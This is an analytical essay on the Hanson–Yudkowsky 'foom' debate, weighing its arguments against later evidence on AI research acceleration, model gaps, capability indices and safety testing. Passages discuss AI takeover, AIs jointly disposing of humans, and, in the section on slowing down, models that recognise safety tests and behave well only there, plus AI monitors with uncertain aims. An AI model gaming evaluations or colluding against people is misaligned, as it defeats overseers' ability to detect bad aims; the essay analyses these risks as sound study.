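In "What Core Argument?" Hanson quoted Yudkowsky's question about large insights and treated the paragraphs after it, about the flaws of human brains and the vast range of possible minds, as the answer. He agreed that evolution's clumsiness leaves room for better architectures. But that doesn't show how much architecture contributes compared with content, or how quickly anyone could find many powerful improvements. Yudkowsky replied that the question was unrelated to the paragraphs Hanson had quoted and was just what he had been working on that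 day. He also said that correcting visible flaws in human thinking could speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson said he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

By this time misunderstandings were getting in the way. On 2 December Yudkowsky had written that Hanson's summary, in which a primitive AI fooms into a sophisticated one, covered only one of the paths he considered possible, though a major one. The next day he summarised Hanson's position and warned that he might be attacking "a straw misrepresentation", since he thought Hanson had done the same to him. When Hanson tried again on 9 December to describe Yudkowsky's views, with a story about a team of geniuses who create a God to rule everyone, Yudkowsky said it didn't represent them "even poorly".

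In "What I Think, If Not Why", Yudkowsky then listed his positions without defending them. Two of them would have been useful to know much earlier. He thought that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument, and that architecture was mostly a matter of deep insights. He admitted that he had not yet discussed the second point much on the blog. So Hanson had named the right question in "Wrapping Up" four days earlier, and Yudkowsky had hardly argued for his answer.

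### Was it a crux?

A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change one's mind about the main question. About eight years after these posts, the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, published a technique called double crux. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for another claim B that they also disagree about, where either would change his mind about A if he turned out to be wrong about B. Then they investigate B. Hanson did not use the term, and it would be unfair to expect him to have followed the method.

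Hanson restated his opponent's view, said which part he accepted, identified the doubt that troubled him most, and said what he was still waiting to hear. But he didn't say what evidence would change his mind. He ranked his doubts by how hard each claim was to believe, not by how much depended on it. He also treated his doubt about architecture as a consequence of his doubt about speed. A week later he reversed this, treating architecture as what decides whether one AI could pull ahead.

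The table applies the later standard to the three main candidates, with "one AI will take over the world" as claim A.

| Claim B | Would Hanson change his mind if it were true? | Would Yudkowsky change his mind if it were false? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A foom takes about a week | Only if one project speeds up and the others don't | No, because two years would be fast enough |
| Gains stay inside one AI | Probably, but this is close to claim A itself | Probably, but he would still expect AIs as a group to threaten people |
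| One team can quickly find many powerful architectural insights | Probably | Not necessarily, because he saw other routes to a foom |

On 9 December, Yudkowsky gave the reason for the last entry. He offered several separate arguments for a sudden rise, including the feedback loop and the sudden gain in hardware, and said that any one of them might be enough. Having several arguments makes a conclusion more secure but a double crux harder to find, because an opponent who refutes one argument still has to answer the others.

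The second row matters for what people should do about AI. Under "Wrapping Up", Yudkowsky pointed out that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't outrun one another than that they won't collectively outrun humans. He expected AIs that didn't care about people to agree easily on getting rid of humans. Hanson replied that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those institutions by exterminating people. Even if they had settled locality in Hanson's favour, they would still have disagreed about this.

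### The 2011 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The question was whether those who start an intelligence explosion would soon control a much larger share of the world than those who started farming or industry had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson said this probably showed little about him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

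In answer to an audience question, Hanson and Yudkowsky did agree that a quicker rise from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability would make a local takeover more likely, as long as everything else keeps its old speed. Hanson explained that a year is a long time if the world economy doubles every month. He compared intelligence to the quality of New York City, which lies in thousands of small things, while Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a single machine with a function.

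In a new summary on 3 July, Hanson asked how "chunky" and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. He imagined a team that builds an AI around one such insight. If the AI finds further insights faster than all the other teams together, it can rebuild itself repeatedly, until it learns so well that within a few weeks it knows more than the rest of the world. This version treats speed as a result of architecture rather than a separate doubt. Hanson also excluded advantages that every AI team would have, such as fast chips and code that can modify itself. The summary is his clearest statement of the crux, and it would have made a better fourth paragraph of doubts in 2008 than the three one-line questions.

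Hanson thought such insights were rare. He wrote that research on innovation finds most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that older AI researchers usually see new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. Yudkowsky had argued from the way humans came to dominate chimpanzees. Hanson replied that the human advantage was culture, which brings little benefit until a species has enough of it to accumulate knowledge, so no great change in brain architecture was necessary.

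In a LessWrong discussion of this summary, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), one reader raised a difficulty for Hanson. Suppose AI improves gradually and publicly until everyone has machines as clever as chimpanzees. If the remaining step to human level is small, a single group might take it in secret and then run the result on cheap computers. Hanson's account of culture doesn't remove this worry, because a threshold that depends on culture can still give a large advantage to whoever crosses it first, unless others can cross it soon afterwards. Hanson did say that chimpanzees couldn't copy humans, whereas latecomers to farming and industry could copy the pioneers, so the question is again how well AI projects can copy one another.

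Another reader noticed that Hanson usually summarised Yudkowsky's last point before answering it, while Yudkowsky seemed not to do the same. Other readers thought the two had mostly talked past each other and never reached their core disagreement. Hanson did find the question they disagreed on in December 2008, so that criticism is too harsh on this point, but it is fair about much of what followed.

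In his summary, Sotala lists fifteen factors that Hanson thought would affect how far the best competitor gets ahead, and reports that Yudkowsky didn't dispute the list. One is how much quality depends on a few crucial choices, which restates the question about architecture. Others include information leaks, shared standards, and whether competitors need one another's products. Researchers can study each factor separately in real industries, which may be a more practical way to continue the debate.

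But such studies might not resolve the disagreement Sotala also describes about how far past economic growth is a guide to AI. In 2012 Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to its favourite historical comparison. Hanson answered in February 2013 that he used history only as a weak guide. He still wanted a specific reason to expect that an AI's ability to redesign itself would cause another jump in growth, and thought economics was still the best place to look for that reason.

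## Which of Hanson's doubts have held up?

Hanson's doubt about speed has held up so far. The evidence on architecture is mixed, although gains have spread between projects much as he expected. His hope that fast brain emulations would be around to manage a foom has fared worst. His other two doubts, about a single measure of "smarts" and about slowing an AI down to see what it wants, raised good questions that have only partial answers.

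### Verdicts in hindsight

The most thorough attempt to score the debate is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, published on LessWrong in 2023. The reviewer searched the ebook for predictions that the following fifteen years could test, and kept mostly those that seemed to come up several times. The reviewer then gave each point to the man whose view would have made the outcome less surprising.

| Question | Who did better, according to the reviewer |
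| --- | --- |
| Was Cyc a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
| Would AI come before brain emulations? | Yudkowsky, by a little, since both men were very unsure about dates |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Hanson, who expected designs to converge |
| Do improvements in one project help the others? | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it |
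| Does the right architecture make human knowledge unimportant? | Unclear |
| Will a few big insights be enough? | Hanson, unless the question is whether simple designs work |

The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead, but thought that weighting the questions differently could give anything from a tie to a clear win for him. None of these questions is about what happens once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, so the score is only indirect evidence about foom. Readers disagreed with several verdicts, and one commented that a prediction may have been no better than astrology if people still dispute how it turned out.

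Yudkowsky has fared worst on computing power. He had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Deep learning (training large neural networks on a lot of data) took off in 2012, when researchers ran an image-recognition network called AlexNet on graphics chips, which let them make it far bigger. The computing power researchers used for training runs then doubled every six months until 2020. Yudkowsky has since attributed this to the researchers' limitations. He may be right that a method that needs much less computing power exists, but anyone who relied on his 2008 view would have been badly surprised by the industry that followed.

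Yudkowsky, however, claimed in 2021 that he had come off better than Hanson in the debate. One of his examples was GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do many kinds of task with a fairly simple design. He thought Hanson's view had ruled this out. The reviewer searched the ebook for the argument Yudkowsky remembered making about this and could not find it. Yudkowsky conceded that deep learning had become general faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson, but he thought this put reality even further from Hanson's view than his own had been. But GPT-3 got its range of abilities from training on human writing, without rewriting its own algorithms, so much of the generality came before the self-improvement feedback loop that was supposed to produce it.

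The two men had already argued about AlphaGo Zero, a program that in 2017 learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Hanson had expected the need for accumulated human knowledge to hold back rapid gains, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the program had discarded centuries of Go knowledge and played better as a result. Hanson replied that this was very weak evidence, because his view had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly without such knowledge. His reply is fair for Go, where a program can produce its own data by playing against itself. Later language models learned from a large fraction of everything people have written, which is closer to what Hanson expected of a general system.

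In 2023 Hanson still put the chance of AI doom below 1%, according to the reviewer, while Yudkowsky put it above 99%. The two may not mean the same thing by doom. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a list of his interviews, includes one from August 2023 titled "AIs will be our kids, not our killers". If Hanson thinks of powerful AIs as descendants, he might accept some outcomes that Yudkowsky would call a catastrophe.

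### Speed

The most direct evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent evaluator that had access to internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

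*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

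METR has now roughly measured something like the feedback loop that Yudkowsky predicted, though people are still part of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers must be working to double the overall pace:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
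2. Better algorithms need experiments as well as researchers' work. If both matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. Tripling it on the same computers takes 3² = 9 times as much labour, and doubling it takes 4 times as much.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the labour needed to keep up the new pace keeps rising. Cotra's guess for the present is about ten times.

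Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. All of this is very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, a tenfold speed-up in research work produces only a twofold speed-up in results, which is considerable damping of the kind Hanson stressed. Cotra still finds the result alarming, because better models should speed up research further. Naively extrapolating that compounding gives superintelligence within a year.

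AI progress so far has been far slower than a foom in a week. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a METR measure of the length of software tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they would take a human programmer. GPT-4 could complete 4-minute tasks in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks in February 2026. The length rose 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every five months. At that pace, a thousandfold gain would take about four years. Even at twice that pace, it would take about two years, which is about a hundred times longer than a week.

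But METR's finding does not rule out a foom later. Yudkowsky's scenario starts slowly, so a period of modest acceleration fits it about as well as it fits Hanson's. By 2021 Yudkowsky also thought that ordinary training might take AI a long way before a runaway began. He was confident of a runaway only for an AI well above the level of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, and his confidence fell at lower levels. His view is therefore consistent with years of steady progress and hard to test before the dangerous stage.

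Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. He divides the loop into three links. Better models now supply much more research labour than he had expected. That labour has doubled the pace without running short of computing power for experiments. This rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still appear later. More research effort also seems to improve the models slightly more than he had thought. He expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, even if it doesn't accelerate further.

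METR found a larger speed-up than some well-informed people had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The evidence on speed so far favours Hanson, who expected very fast growth spread over years, but the latest surprise was some evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

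### Architecture and locality

Hanson doubted that anyone would soon find an architecture good enough for a foom. The most important new architecture since then is the transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Developers now use it for text, images and speech, but much of the later progress came from giving it more data and computing power. The reviewer of the debate noted that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model listed more people for data (18) than for architecture. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. One reader disagreed, and bet that people would soon match GPT-4 with simple code and at most two new insights.

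More recently, better methods seem to have mattered more. If extra computing power does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, better algorithms and training methods are the most likely explanation. The research group Epoch AI also found an acceleration that seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Training models to do this was a large insight of the sort Yudkowsky had in mind, but it soon spread. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1, which anyone can download and run, only 130 days after the first proprietary model with the same score.

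Raschka measures such gaps from the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. In cybersecurity, the gap in October was six to seven months, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The leading companies are also close to one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on Epoch's general index, with Google's best model tied with another Claude model below them.

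These gaps are small because growth is still fairly slow. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, and that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. If task length doubled every week and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would be more than half a million.

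Public comparisons also leave out companies' private models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only if one includes its internal models. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's report to protect information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic is starting to look like Hanson's imaginary company UberTool, which planned to keep its gains to itself. Unlike the UberTool of that plan, however, Anthropic has strong competitors close behind or level with it.

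Hanson has been right so far about sharing and convergence. The evidence on architecture doesn't clearly favour either man, because large insights have mattered but have needed enormous amounts of data and computing power to work.

### A single "smarts" parameter

Researchers now routinely summarise an AI's ability in one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, and METR's published estimate relies on Anthropic's internal version of it. A single number alone does not answer Hanson's doubt, since anyone can average scores on unrelated skills. A better test is whether the number predicts how well a model will do at tasks the index leaves out.

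A single measure of general ability probably captures some of AI progress, because newer models tend to be better at most things, but it misses a lot. Mozilla gives Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models as about four months, compared with six to seven months in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models went in six months from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Yet when Epoch's researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, they concluded that AI could not yet replace them. Epoch also warns that progress may not have sped up recently on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

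Because of this unevenness, the two parts of Yudkowsky's scenario could happen at different times, with an AI becoming very good at improving AI before it was able to take over. Much of AI research consists of programming and experiments with measurable results, and AI has improved fastest at that kind of work. This doubt is a draw, because Hanson was right that one number hides important differences, but Yudkowsky was right that a single system could be good at a wide range of tasks.

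### Slowing down to see what an AI wants

Developers can do some of what Hanson suggested. They can stop between versions, test a model before releasing it and let outsiders check their conclusions. In March 2026, for example, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after reading an unredacted copy.

Such tests become much less informative if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model with bad aims misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises none of them, it has only about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten independent tests, so ten passes are strong evidence that a model is safe. But if it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, it passes each test 95% of the time and all ten about 60% of the time. A safe model would also pass all ten, so ten passes are then very weak evidence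 of safety. A failure is still informative, so testing is better at finding bad aims than at ruling them out. Slowing down gives developers time to build better tests or study how the model works internally, but running more of the same tests would not help much.

Developers must also notice when it is time to slow down. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra argued on 6 November that the company had already crossed it, and on 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A company that has defined the danger point in writing could still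 recognise it months late, which would be far too late in a fast foom.

Hanson was right that slower growth gives people a better chance to examine an AI. But the evidence on what they can learn by doing so favours Yudkowsky, who warned that the same behaviour can fit many different aims.

### Brain emulations as monitors

In 2008 Hanson described emulation as the kind of machine intelligence he understood best. He imagined dozens of groups competing to build the first emulation, with imitators close behind the winner. Carl Shulman replied that the first successful project could copy its best researchers and run the copies at high speed to improve the emulation software. If Shulman was right, emulations might start a foom, and the rest of the world would then need someone to monitor them. Hanson and Yudkowsky include both arguments in their ebook.

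Neither argument has had a real test, because AI came before emulations. The reviewer of the debate wrote in 2023 that emulations looked as distant as they had in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats machine learning's faster progress as a reason to give Hanson's position less weight. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is far from a working emulation.

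The evidence on this point clearly favours Yudkowsky. Developers who want a monitor that thinks as fast as an AI must now use another AI. An AI monitor lacks much of the appeal of Hanson's idea, because an emulation would have started with a known person's values, while the AI monitor's aims may be as uncertain as those of the system it watches.
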